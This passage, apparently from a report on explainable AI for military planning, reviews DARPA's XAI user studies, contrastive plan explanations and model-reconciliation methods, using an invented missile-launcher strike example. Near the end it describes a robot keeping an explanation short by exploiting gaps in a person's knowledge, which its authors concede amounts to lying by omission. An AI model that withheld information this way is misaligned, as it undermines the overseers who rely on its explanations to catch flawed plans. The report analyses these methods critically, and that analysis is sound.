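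DARPA originally wanted all developers to face common test problems in the program's second phase. It later decided that a variety of domains would be more valuable, and the evaluators scored the design of each team's user study instead. This left no common measure for comparing the teams' explanations.

Turek counts about 12,700 participants in the program's user studies. Some 10,800 worked through a study on their own, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. His totals do not show how many participants were military.

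### Three studies with autonomous agents

Charles River Analytics, a contractor that worked on both challenge problems, first tried to explain a program that had learned to play the Atari game Amidar. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) recall in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that the program seemed to dodge its enemies skilfully. They wanted to explain its moves by saying what it would have done if, for example, an enemy had not been there. But the program's responses to such changes followed no pattern they could find. When they removed enemies or marked part of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule. Druce and colleagues compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so, and concluded that there was no explanation to give for its actions.

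For their main user study, they built a small battle in StarCraft II. The player defended a base with two groups of five marines against three attackers, and could control both groups or hand one to an AI helper. Each surviving marine earned 20 points and the base's supply depot up to 100, so a perfect defense scored 300. The researchers made the helper fail on purpose in about a third of the attacks. In one version, it stopped shooting whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd. Players did best if they worked out when to use the helper, so the task resembles a simple form of deciding which machine-composed plans to accept.

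The participants were gamers with 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft II and no background in AI. They played without the helper, then with it, and then again after receiving explanations of its recorded actions. Their understanding and scores improved after the explanations, and Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without them. Players chose better moments to use the helper and found ways around its faults, such as by drawing enemies out of the bottom left quarter. The paper does not give the number of participants. Because the explanations came last, practice may account for part of the gain.

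Some players never reached that point. A few gave up on the helper after it failed several times. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail in that way. These beliefs shifted only after the researchers had participants read explanations aloud, reflect on them and compare clear examples of good and bad behavior. Commanders could also struggle to accept an accurate explanation of a strange plan, and they would rarely have an hour with an instructor. The planted faults were also easier to explain than most real ones, since each followed a rule that fit in one sentence.

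A second study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), tested which kind of explanation helps. Researchers at Oregon State University, which ran another of the autonomy teams, built a simple strategy game in which an AI agent chose one of four quarters of a map to attack. They recruited 124 students who had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI. At each of 14 decisions, a student predicted the agent's target and then saw what the agent did. Along with the agent's action, one group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected the agent's estimates. Another group saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

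The reward bars come from splitting up the agent's objective. The agent learned a function Q(s,a), which estimates the future score it can expect if it takes action a in state s, and it chose the action with the highest value. A single number gives no clue to the reasons behind it. Anderson and colleagues therefore had the agent learn a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, so that

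Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a),

where c runs over the six types. Displayed as bars, these estimates let a person compare two actions and see which gains and losses made the agent prefer one.

At the end, the students described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Students who saw both displays scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but those who saw only one did not. The bars seem to have contributed more than the maps. Students who had the bars, with or without the maps, did significantly better than those who did not (p = 0.012), while the effect of the maps was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). Students' success at predicting the agent's next attack varied widely from one decision to another, and no group improved over the session.

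The agent also had an unplanned flaw. Its estimates included large penalties for damage to friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight students pointed this out, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The bars made the error possible to notice, but most students who saw them missed it.

A third project was much closer to military planning. A team led by the Palo Alto Research Center built a system called COGLE around simulated drones that deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. Users had to decide which of two imperfect drones was better for a mission. The explanations described in words the advantages of a drone's flight plan and why that drone could achieve them, and marked on a map the obstacles that users might have overlooked. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) report in *Explaining autonomous drones* that explanations users received after deciding had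 only a small effect on their ability to tell by themselves which drone was better. They suggest that explanations given before the decision would be more useful for tasks with many possible combinations. This suggestion is a reflection on a disappointing result rather than a finding, but it matches the commander's situation, in which the explanation comes with the plan.

### Lessons at the end of the program

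Turek's summary of the user studies makes two claims that apply directly to flawed plans. He writes that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong and particularly valuable for unusual cases, but that the mental effort of interpreting them can hinder users' performance. Both claims are plausible, but his slides give no figures for either effect, so a commander can't use them to estimate how much longer it takes to read an explanation or how many flawed plans the extra time would help catch. The source the slides cite for the user studies is a May 2019 report on the first round of evaluations, when the teams were still testing their systems on problems they had chosen themselves.

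Turek also notes that users prefer systems that explain their decisions. This is a weak reason to give explanations to people who must reject bad plans, since a person can like an explanation without doing the task any better. According to Turek, explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough that users need help. Reviewing ten linked kill chains would easily meet that condition. He adds that the measures can change over time, so a single session may not show how people will use explanations after months of working with them.

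Advice from users had a stronger effect on trust than explanations alone. In work on self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, people gave the software written rules covering things it had not learned, which improved the cars' safety and users' trust. The same approach would suit the planner that ignored cloud. A battle manager who noticed the error could tell the software not to send infrared-guided weapons through cloud, and the correction would apply to later plans too.

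The program's managers found no explanation that suited everybody. Developers, operators and officials who have to certify a system need different things from an explanation, and the studies above show that what works also depends on the time available. Druce and colleagues abandoned their first StarCraft II scenario because nobody without a background in AI could learn enough about such a complex helper in an hour. DARPA had also asked the program's psychologists for a computational model that would predict how effective an explanation would be, but they produced descriptive models instead. Developers therefore still have to test an explanation of a plan on people to find out whether it works.

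### What applies to plans

The program's evaluation method applies to plans almost unchanged. Researchers could give staff officers a set of plans, some of them flawed, and compare officers who receive explanations with officers who do not. The comparison with a system that cannot explain itself matters less here, because a planner that searches a written model can compose the same plans with or without an explanation.

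Task performance would need to be reported as two separate rates, the catch rate (the share of flawed plans rejected) and the false rejection rate (the share of sound plans rejected), because overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error. Suppose that 30 of 100 plans are flawed, roughly the share reported for one vendor's recommendations in DASH-2. One reviewer rejects 15 of the flawed plans and none of the sound ones. Another rejects all 30 flawed plans and 15 of the 70 sound ones. Both have judged 85 plans correctly, but the first has approved 15 flawed plans and the second has rejected 15 sound ones.

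Saliency maps and feature weights are much less useful for plans. In the launcher example, they might show that the fighter's hit probability and the deadline most influenced the recommended kill chain, but not that the fighter would be late if the commander insisted on radar.

 

Such methods have critics even when used on classifiers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticizes LIME, a widely used tool that fits a simple model around a single prediction, for not clearly separating correlation from causation. With a planner, an analyst can test for causes instead of guessing, by changing an input, running the planner again and seeing whether the plan changes.

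Reward bars fit plans better because they compare two options on each part of the objective. In the example with two launchers and a single fighter, a planner could show the expected hits on each launcher. Its own plan scores 0.63 on the first launcher and 0.72 on the second. The plan a puzzled reviewer has in mind, which sends the fighter against the first launcher, scores 0.72 and 0. The reviewer can see that the planner gave up 0.09 on the first launcher to gain 0.72 on the second.

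Unlike the Amidar agent, a planner that searches exhaustively for the best plan in a written model can say definitely what would happen if circumstances changed, but it may give too many answers. Druce and colleagues illustrate the problem with a philosopher's example in which flowers die after neither the gardener nor the Queen of England waters them. Either could have saved the flowers, but people blame only the gardener, and nobody knows how to automate that judgment in general. The recommended chain against the launcher would change if the drone's success probability fell below 0.7, if the deadline dropped below 16 minutes or if the satellite failed, and also after countless combinations of smaller changes. A commander has time for perhaps two of these, and software cannot reliably pick the two that matter.

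DARPA worked on composing kill webs in a separate program, ACK. Turek's slides end with the problem of evaluating decisions when every course of action is bad and no answer is clearly right. He proposes giving the same scenarios to trusted decision-makers and to the person or software under test, then measuring how closely their choices align. This would help evaluate plans that have no correct answer to check against, but it would also count against a planner whose best plan is one that no experienced officer would have chosen.

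## How does a planner answer "why this plan and not that one"?

A commander who asks why a plan uses a camera drone usually has another way of finding the target in mind. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who reviewed philosophy and psychology research on explanation, argues that most why-questions are about why one thing happened rather than another, even if the person asking names only the first. An answer that compares the two is called a contrastive explanation.

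If the person does not state the foil, the answer may address the wrong one. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) repeats a philosopher's example about the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks and not other places, but the questioner may have wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Similarly, a commander who asks "Why the drone?" may prefer the radar aircraft, or may think that an earlier report has already confirmed the launcher's position and that no sensor needs to fly.

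A comparison is also shorter than a full explanation, because it can leave out everything the two plans share. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) describes software that compares two robot plans and reports only the differences. For a plan with hundreds of steps, this could shorten a briefing from an hour to a minute.

### The questions people ask

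Krarup and colleagues tested whether people's questions about plans imply a foil. They showed 15 participants videos of plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 asked "why", six "what" and five "how". They sorted the questions by the change each implied, and seven types covered 151 of them, or about 90 percent. The other 17 were the 11 "what" and "how" questions and six "why" questions about something other than the plan, such as the animation in the videos. The table gives an invented example of each type for the launcher plan.

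| Question type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 | Why use the drone? |
| Why this action here and not that one? | 35 | Why the drone and not the radar aircraft? |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 | Why not use the missile battery? |
| Why this order and not the reverse? | 10 | Why does the fighter leave after the drone reports, and not before? |
| Why does this action fall outside a certain period? | 6 | Why does the fighter not strike in the first 15 minutes? |
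| Why at this time and not a certain amount earlier or later? | 6 | Why does the fighter not leave three minutes sooner? |
| Why is there no such action within a certain period? | 2 | Why does the drone not look again after the strike? |

Almost half the questions were of the first type, which challenges a step without proposing a substitute. The planner then has to find the best plan that omits that step.

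The participants knew the planning model well, and Krarup and colleagues limited their hypothesis to people who do. They report different results from studies of unfamiliar systems. When people assessed a program that played StarCraft, more than 70 percent of their questions were "what" questions, mostly meant to uncover hidden information about the game. During development of an automated drilling system, users first asked about the model as a whole, and asked about particular actions only once they trusted it. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) also concentrates on people who know the model relatively well. A staff officer new to a planner would probably start by asking what it takes into account, which none of the seven types covers.

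### From a question to a second plan

Krarup and colleagues wrote a program that works with an existing planner. The user selects a plan, chooses one of the seven question types from a menu and fills in the actions or times. The program turns the question into a constraint, φ, that the foil satisfies and the current plan does not. It adds φ to the planning model M to make a restricted model, M × φ, in which every plan is also a plan for M. The same planner solves the restricted model and returns a hypothetical plan, which a separate program checks against the original model. The screen shows the two plans side by side with their costs, and colors mark the steps that the planner added, removed or rescheduled. The user can then question either plan, and each new constraint adds to the earlier ones.

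The planning languages in common use cannot directly express an instruction such as "use the radar aircraft". Krarup and colleagues therefore rewrite the model so that it has the same effect, a step they call compilation. In the notation M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩, the program forces the planner to use an action a by adding a new fact, done_a:

F′ = F ∪ {done_a}, adds′(a) = adds(a) ∪ {done_a}, G′ = G ∪ {done_a}

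The new fact is false at the start, only a can make it true, and the goal requires it, so every valid plan must contain a. To forbid a, the program adds a fact that is true at the start and that a deletes:

F′ = F ∪ {unused_a}, I′ = I ∪ {unused_a}, dels′(a) = dels(a) ∪ {unused_a}, G′ = G ∪ {unused_a}

No action can restore unused_a, so any plan that contains action a fails to achieve the goal. The planner needs no changes, because the restricted model is an ordinary planning problem.

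When a user asks about replacing one action with another, the program keeps the plan up to that step, substitutes the user's action and has the planner continue from the resulting state. The resulting plan can be poor because the earlier steps prepared for a different continuation. A user who does not mind where in the plan the new action goes can instead forbid the old action and require the new one.

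If the commander asks, "Why the camera drone and not the radar aircraft?", the program rules out the drone and requires the radar aircraft. The fighter would then arrive three minutes too late, so the planner returns the chain of radar aircraft, satellite and missile battery. That chain has a 0.56 probability of success, compared with 0.72 for the original.

The commander asked about one change but sees two, and would naturally ask next why the fighter is gone. If the program forces the fighter into the plan as well, no plan meets the deadline. The commander still doesn't know how much of the 0.16 drop in success probability is due to the radar and how much to the deadline. The chain from radar aircraft to satellite to fighter would show this, but it never appears on the screen because it misses the deadline. Its success probability is 0.64, so the radar's lower reliability accounts for 0.08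 of the drop and the deadline for the other 0.08.

The commander might then ask what would happen if the launcher stayed for 25 minutes. The method cannot answer this, because it can only add constraints, and a later deadline relaxes one. Someone would have to change the model to answer it.

A second plan is most useful when a step looks pointless. In Krarup and colleagues' warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets to prepared shelves. The plan takes 20 minutes. After Tom has prepared the last shelf, he drives on to another shelf where he has nothing to do. If a user asks why and the program plans again without that move, the new plan takes 23.5 minutes. Tom now blocks the shelf, so Jerry cannot deliver the second pallet there and Tom has to fetch it himself. The user can find the purpose of the move by comparing the two plans, but has to work it out from the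 lists of actions.

### When the alternative is unfairly weak

A planner can satisfy a user's constraint without testing the idea behind it. Krarup and colleagues forced Tom to prepare a shelf that the original plan did not use. In the new plan, Tom prepared the shelf and the robots then carried out the original plan, which raised the total time to 23 minutes. This makes the extra shelf look like a waste of time, but the planner had not tried to find a plan that used it. Fox and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem, in which the planner undoes the user's action and returns to the old plan. They suggested forbidding this, but noted that the planner could still return to the old plan a few steps later.

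Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter compilation, which tracks every fact that the forced action helps to bring about and requires at least one of them to be a goal. In the resulting plan, Tom put a pallet on the extra shelf, picked it up again and carried it to its destination, and the total rose to 29 minutes. The shelf now contributed to the goal only in a formal sense. In a military plan where several sensors can fly at once, a planner forced to use the radar aircraft might send it behind the drone, where it would add nothing. A commander who saw only the two totals could conclude that using radar was a bad idea, even though the plan never relied on it.

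The comparison can also mislead if the planner does not search exhaustively. If the planner returns the best plan it finds in three minutes, a worse hypothetical plan shows only that the planner found nothing better in that time. A planner can check every chain for one launcher, but its answer for ten launchers that share assets would be harder to rely on.

### The cost of asking

Every question requires the planner to run again, so Krarup and colleagues measured how much longer the restricted problems took. They used four problems from each of three standard benchmarks, which involve scheduling a space station crew, stacking crates with trucks and hoists, and running elevators. For each problem they generated ten random questions of each type, or 840 in all. The planner usually had three minutes per question. The median extra time to find a first plan was below four seconds for every problem.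 On one hard problem, the planner was about a minute faster on the median restricted version than on the original, because a constraint can also rule out dead ends. Individual cases ranged from 245 seconds faster to 117 seconds slower.

For 86 of the 840 questions, the planner found no plan in the time allowed. The median planning times exclude these failures. Thirty of them were among the 120 questions that removed an action from the plan, the type that the 15 participants had asked most often. Some of those actions may have been necessary, but Krarup and colleagues could not tell whether no plan existed without them or the planner had failed to find one. Similarly, a commander who asked "why use the drone?" and got no second plan would not know whether a plan without the drone was possible.

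Long conversations did not usually make the problems much harder. In another experiment, the researchers added up to 12 random constraints, covering most of the question types, one after another to each of 30 problems. With five minutes for each run, the planner still found plans for 20 of the problems after all 12 constraints were added. But these were small benchmark problems, and the researchers did not test operations in which many kill chains share the same aircraft. If a restricted version of a problem takes about as long to solve as the original, a staff with software as fast as DASH-2's could ask several questions a minute.

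### What users thought of the comparison

The second study by Krarup and colleagues tested the finished program on 20 volunteers, including students, engineers, software developers, researchers, a chemist and a copywriter. They imagined themselves as warehouse employees and questioned the plan for Tom and Jerry until they felt they understood it. Ten saw the hypothetical plan beside the original, with the differences colored and the costs highlighted. The other ten saw the same two plans without colors or highlighting. Because both groups saw two plans, the study tested the display, not the value of having a second plan.

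Median satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 in the first group and 3 in the second. The first group also spent slightly longer with the program (24 minutes against 21) and asked more questions (5.1 on average against 3.7). Krarup and colleagues report a highly significant difference in satisfaction (t = 5.57, p ≈ 0.0000001), but with two groups of ten people, this t would give a larger p-value. The test seems to have counted each person's answers to several questions as separate observations, which would overstate the evidence.

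In their comments, participants praised the comparison but also wanted reasons. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", and another wanted the explanation as a sentence. The researchers did not plant any errors in the plan or ask participants to judge whether it was sound, so the study cannot show whether a second plan helps people reject a bad one.

### Asking in ordinary language

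*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the question menu to systems in which quantities such as fuel change continuously between decisions. Selecting a question from a menu is precise but slow, and the user has to know the planning model's names for things. Other recent work uses language models to let people ask in their own words, while conventional software still does the planning.

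In the largest test of this kind, reported in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people without special training were asked to plan a family's afternoon. They were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They could not fit in all 19 possible goals, each of which was worth a number of points. The software answered questions by naming the goals that conflicted, and did not produce a second plan. About half the participants chose questions from a list and got answers in a fixed wording. The others could type questions freely, and a small language model matched each one to a known question type, passed it to the explanation software and put the result into ordinary language.

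The researchers checked 100 of the typed or selected questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. In most of the errors, the model asked for unnecessary clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up to the last one. Participants with the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful than the others did, but their plans were not significantly better, averaging 20.8 points out of 27 against 20.5 for those who used the list. The researchers did not measure whether the language model's summaries of the answers were accurate. A commander would need to know this, because a fluent summary could leave out an important conflict.

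People also struggled to think of questions. Fouilhé and colleagues noticed this in a pilot study and added a feature that suggested one to three questions for each plan. Participants took about 62 percent of their questions from these suggestions. Suggestions would help a hurried commander too, but they would also influence which parts of a plan the commander examined. A language model given only the contents of the planning model is unlikely to suggest a question about something the planning model omits.

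Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, use a language model only to write the answer. Their method applies to optimization problems, in which software chooses the best-scoring values that satisfy a set of constraints. It turns the user's question into a constraint, as Krarup and colleagues do, and adds another that requires the new solution to score at least as well as the old one. If such a solution exists, the user's alternative is as good as the recommendation. If not, the software finds a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were dropped. It links the constraints that involve the same decisions and labels each with a prepared sentence, and the language model turns the result into a paragraph.

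In one example from Lera-Leri and colleagues, a student asks why a degree plan does not put an introductory programming course in the fourth of six semesters. If it did, a later course that runs only in spring would have to wait until the sixth semester. A compulsory course that depends on that later course runs only in autumn, and no autumn would be left. In tests on degree plans and project schedules, they found that the language model gave more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors when it was given these linked constraints.

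For the launcher, their method would give a different answer from the side-by-side comparison. The software would require the radar aircraft and a success probability of at least 0.72. The minimal conflict contains only these two requirements and the rule that every chain needs a weapon, because a chain with the radar reaches at most 0.64, even with the fighter. From the side-by-side comparison, a commander might think that three more minutes would make the radar the better choice. This answer would prevent that mistake, because the deadline is not part of the conflict.

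Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out the size of the difference because they think numerical comparisons make poor explanations. But commanders would often want the number. If the radar chain were only 0.01 worse, a commander might choose it for reasons the model does not include, such as keeping the drone for another task.

### Which flaws a second plan can reveal

Of the five kinds of flaw an order can contain, this method best exposes incomplete search. Suppose a staff officer asks why the single jamming aircraft in the earlier example does not support the second strike, and the plan that includes the officer's foil is valid in the same model and scores higher on the same objective. The first search must then have missed that plan.

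Krarup and colleagues found that, on their harder problems, many random questions led to better plans than the original, even though the planner had the same amount of time. In one case, the constraint added by a question shortened a plan of about 256 time units by about 85. Since random questions can lead to such improvements, a staff could have software try hundreds of foils before the commander sees the plan, and keep any plan that scores better.

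A wrong objective is harder to detect, because the plan with the foil will score worse on that objective and the reviewer has to notice that it is still the better plan. With the drifting ship, an officer might ask why no fighters stay close to it. The plan with the foil would keep some there and destroy fewer enemy aircraft. If the screen showed aircraft destroyed as the measure, the officer could see that the planner had been optimizing for the wrong objective. Fox and colleagues propose scoring both plans on a second measure chosen by the user, which for the ship could be the probability that it survives. This would be particularly useful in military planning, since David Smith, one of Krarup's co-authors, argued in 2012 that questions about mission plans often arise because users and planners have different preferences.

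If the input data are wrong, both plans use the same wrong numbers, and comparing them can only show the reviewer which inputs to check. The choice between the drone chain and the radar chain depends on the success probabilities of two sensors and two weapons. A display that listed these would give the commander four numbers to question instead of a whole model, but it would not show which of them was wrong.

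Fox and colleagues describe a different kind of check, for plans that have gone out of date. The check, already part of the robot planning system ROSPlan, collects the facts that a plan's actions depend on and that are expected to stay fixed, such as a connection between two places. It sends an alert if any of them changes, which helps answer the question "why do I need to replan now?"

If the model leaves out a relevant factor, the comparison can lead a commander who trusts it to drop a correct objection. Suppose cloud over the launcher reduces the camera drone's chance of confirming the target from 0.9 to 0.3. The chain with the drone and the fighter now succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Cloud barely affects radar, so the chain with the radar aircraft and the battery still has a probability of 0.56, more than twice as high. A commander who sees the cloud and asks "why the camera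 drone and not the radar aircraft?" is right to object. But the model doesn't include weather, so the screen still shows 0.72 for the drone's chain and 0.56 for the radar aircraft's.

The commander could not enter the objection as a constraint either. Krarup and colleagues require the user and the planner to share a vocabulary, and a model without weather cannot express the rule "no cameras under cloud". The commander could still forbid this drone flight. The planner would then return the radar chain, which is the right plan, but the screen would show it as a loss of 0.16. With ten launchers under the same cloud, the commander would have to forbid each flight separately. The constraints also apply only to the current problem, so the planner would recommend the drone again for the next launcher unless someone added weather to its model.

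## What if the planner and the commander assume different things?

The commander and the planner assume different things about the cloud over the launcher, and planning again cannot settle which is right. For such cases, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. This approach explains a plan by pointing out where the planner's model of the task differs from the person's. They called an explanation that draws only on the planner's model a "soliloquy", useful mainly to experts who know how the software works internally.

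One example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which can topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised, so it has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block across a room, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the risk of falling would think tucking the arm was pointless. Telling them only that moving requires a tucked arm makes the robot's plan the best one in their model too.

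### The formal statement

Let M_P be the planner's model and M_H the person's (H for human). Write c(π, M) for the total cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if π does not work there, and c*(M) for the lowest cost of any plan in M. A plan needs explaining when

c(π, M_P) = c*(M_P) but c(π, M_H) > c*(M_H),

so that it is the best plan in the planner's model but not in the person's. An explanation is a set of changes that turns M_H into a new model M′, in which the plan's excess cost is smaller:

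c(π, M′) − c*(M′) < c(π, M_H) − c*(M_H).

The explanation is complete if the excess cost falls to zero, because the person's model, M_H, then contains no better plan. Showing that the plan works is not enough, since another mistake in M_H could still make a different plan look better.

To count the changes, Chakraborti and colleagues write each model as a list of single statements about the starting situation, the goals, and the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. Each change either adds to the person's list one statement that appears in M_P or deletes one that does not, so every change brings the person's model closer to the planner's.

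### How much to tell the commander

Suppose, ignoring the cloud, that the commander's figures for the launcher strike are out of date. The commander assumes that the drone succeeds with probability 0.75 (planner: 0.9), that the radar aircraft takes 8 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.95 (planner: 12 minutes and 0.8), and that the missile battery hits with probability 0.6 (planner: 0.7). By the commander's figures, the best chain uses the radar aircraft, the satellite and the fighter, takes 19 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.76. The planner's chain of drone, satellite and fighter appears to succeed with probability only 0.60.

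Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation, which give different answers here.

| Explanation | What the commander learns | Does the planner's chain now look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Full patch: every difference | All four corrections | Yes |
| Plan patch: differences in the plan's own actions | The drone succeeds with 0.9 | No: 0.72 against 0.76 for radar and fighter |
| Smallest sufficient set | The radar aircraft takes 12 minutes | Yes: 0.60 against 0.57 for radar and battery |
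| Smallest lasting set | The radar aircraft takes 12 minutes and the drone succeeds with 0.9 | Yes, and further corrections cannot change this |

The full patch is easy to compute, but it could contain hundreds of statements in a large operation. The plan patch is usually shorter, but it can leave the commander's main error uncorrected. It does so here because that error concerns an aircraft the plan does not use.

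The smallest sufficient set of corrections can stop working later. If the commander learns the battery's true figure the next day, the chain with radar and battery rises to 0.665, and the planner's chain, which the commander still puts at 0.60, looks wrong again. The lasting set prevents this but requires a second correction. There can be more than one lasting set. Correcting both of the radar aircraft's figures would also work, as would correcting the two sensors' success probabilities but not the radar aircraft's time.

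Sreedharan and colleagues describe a shorter explanation for people who have already named an alternative plan. It corrects only enough of the person's assumptions to make the machine's plan look no worse than that alternative. The person may have to ask again, since a third plan could still look better.

### Searching through models

To find the smallest sufficient set, the software starts from the person's model and tries single changes, then pairs, then larger sets, until it reaches a model in which the plan is best. It uses A* search, a standard technique for finding shortest paths, but here each point on the path is a whole planning model. For each model, a planner must solve the task again to find out whether a better plan exists. Chakraborti and colleagues shorten the search by first trying changes that affect either the plan itself or the plan that currently looks best, because no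 other change can affect how the two compare.

The search for the lasting set starts instead from the planner's model and withholds statements from the person one at a time. If withholding some set of statements makes the plan look wrong, the software skips every larger set that contains it. The explanation consists of the statements it could not safely withhold. With ten differences there are 1,024 possible models, and on four block-stacking problems skipping sets this way reduced the number examined to between 32 and 128.

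Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on standard planning problems, after randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the model that represented the person's. In four problems about planetary rovers, the person's model had ten errors, and one or two corrections were enough. In four logistics problems, it had five errors and needed four or five corrections, so the short explanation saved little or nothing over correcting all five.

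Computing time was a harder limit. On one block-stacking problem, finding the smallest sufficient set of corrections took 18 seconds with three differences, 10 minutes with seven and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the full check with a few quick tests, but on two logistics problems it returned three corrections where the exact search needed five, and would have left the person with an alternative that still looked better than the plan. For planning problems in which quantities such as fuel change continuously, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* notes that finding the optimal plan is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in every case. It also questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

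### The test with a mock commander

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people in a study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the study's scenario, a robot inside a building after a disaster had an up-to-date map, and a commander outside had the original one, which did not show the rubble.

In the first experiment, 22 people recruited through an email to students played the robot. Each justified 12 routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's map. Twelve participants were asked only to show that the route worked and was the best, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were asked to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the smallest sufficient set. Some participants also compared the route with particular alternatives and their costs, much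 like the answers produced by replanning with a foil.

In the second experiment, 27 people, most of them between 19 and 31, played the commander. They were paid, and the paper does not describe any of them as officers. On each of 12 maps, a participant saw the robot's route and had to decide whether it was the best one or only workable. Participants earned 50 points for a correct verdict, but lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. They could also pass. High scores brought a bonus of up to $10.

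Participants who asked for explanations mostly reached the right verdict. But after a full patch or a smallest sufficient set, the right verdict was always that the route was the best, so someone who believed every explanation would have scored perfectly on those maps. The plan patches are better evidence that participants could judge what an explanation would prove if it were true. On four or five of the maps, these patches could show only that the route worked, and most participants recognized this.

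Participants never had to judge whether what the robot told them was true. The researchers had warned them that accepting an unworkable route would cost 400 points, but every route in the experiment was workable and the robot's map was always right. The experiment therefore can't show how often people would catch an unworkable plan. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. That trust was justified in this game, but people who had stopped checking would have given the same answers. Everyone could ask for explanations, so there was also no comparison group without them.

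The experiment also tested another way to avoid disagreement, giving people a plan that already fits their model. Participants asked for explanations of these routes much less often, though still about a third of the time. The routes cost 16 on average by the robot's map, against 5.5 for its best ones. A commander given such a plan would see nothing wrong with it and have no reason to ask for the one that cost a third as much.

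### When the planner's model is the wrong one

In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) note that model reconciliation usually assumes the planner's model describes the task correctly. They find this reasonable because the explanation comes from the planner's side, but a commander who has to find flawed plans cannot safely assume it.

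If the commander allows for the cloud but agrees with the planner on everything else, the commander prefers the radar chain, at 0.56 against 0.24. The search then finds a single correction, "the camera drone confirms the target with probability 0.9". This explanation meets all the method's criteria: it is complete, it could not be shorter, and no other statement in the planner's model can overturn it. But it is false, and the search could not have found a true one, because the rule for changes allows only statements from the planner's model.

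A commander who is in a hurry, or who assumes the software has newer information, may accept the 0.9 and approve the strike, but one who remembers the cloud will see at once that 0.9 is a figure for clear weather. The explanation makes the error easier to spot than two plans side by side would, because it gives the commander only the wrong probability to question instead of four probabilities. It would be more useful still if it stated the conditions in which the 0.9 was measured.

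The wording of a correction may also affect whether a commander accepts it. If both models included weather and the commander's contained the statement "the camera drone needs a clear sky", the correction would read "the camera drone does not need a clear sky". Few officers would accept that. A model without weather cannot produce that sentence, and a correction that gives only a number is easier to accept.

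Model reconciliation can expose an error only if the commander does not share it. If the commander's model and the planner's model both leave out the cloud, the plan looks right in both and there is nothing to explain.

### When nobody knows what the commander assumes

The software also needs a copy of the commander's model, which Chakraborti and colleagues simply assumed in 2017. Sreedharan and colleagues deal with the case in which it knows part of that model. They mark each doubtful statement as possible and give it a probability. With k doubtful statements, the person could hold any of 2^k models. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works:

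R(E) = Σ P(M), summed over the possible models M in which the plan is best after the changes E.

An explanation with R(E) = 1 works whatever the person assumes. Checking every model would take far too long, so the software checks two extremes, one where every doubtful statement makes the task as easy as possible and one where it makes the task as hard as possible. If the plan is the best one in the easy model and still works in the hard one, it is the best in all the models in between. The same method can produce one explanation for a whole staff with different assumptions, although each member will hear some corrections they did not need.

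The software can also ask what the commander knows. In one of the book's examples, a robot asks, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" If the answer is yes, the plan is already the best in every model the commander might hold, and the robot can leave out the rest of its explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that one could call this lying by omission, because the robot uses gaps in the person's knowledge to keep its explanation short. When the software has no estimate of the person's model, they suggest learning from users' feedback which explanations suffice, or assuming that the person holds a simplified version of the planner's model.

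Vasileiou and colleagues go further and represent the person's beliefs by degrees. Each statement φ_i gets a weight w_i, and the probability of a possible state of the world ω is

P(ω) = (1/Z) exp(Σ_i w_i · I(ω, φ_i)),

where I is 1 if φ_i is true in ω and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A statement that stands alone with a weight of 2.2 has a probability of about 0.9. Their software looks for an explanation that makes the planner's conclusion more probable to the person while conflicting as little as possible with what the person already believes.

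This is a sensible way to explain a correct plan, but it could hinder a commander who is checking whether the plan is correct. If there were several ways to justify a plan, the software would tend to choose one that avoided the commander's firmest beliefs, yet a firm belief about the weather is what the commander should check the plan against. This part of the work still treats the planner's own model as certain. A planner that could attach doubt to its 0.9 might instead prompt the commander to confirm that figure.

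### Convenient falsehoods

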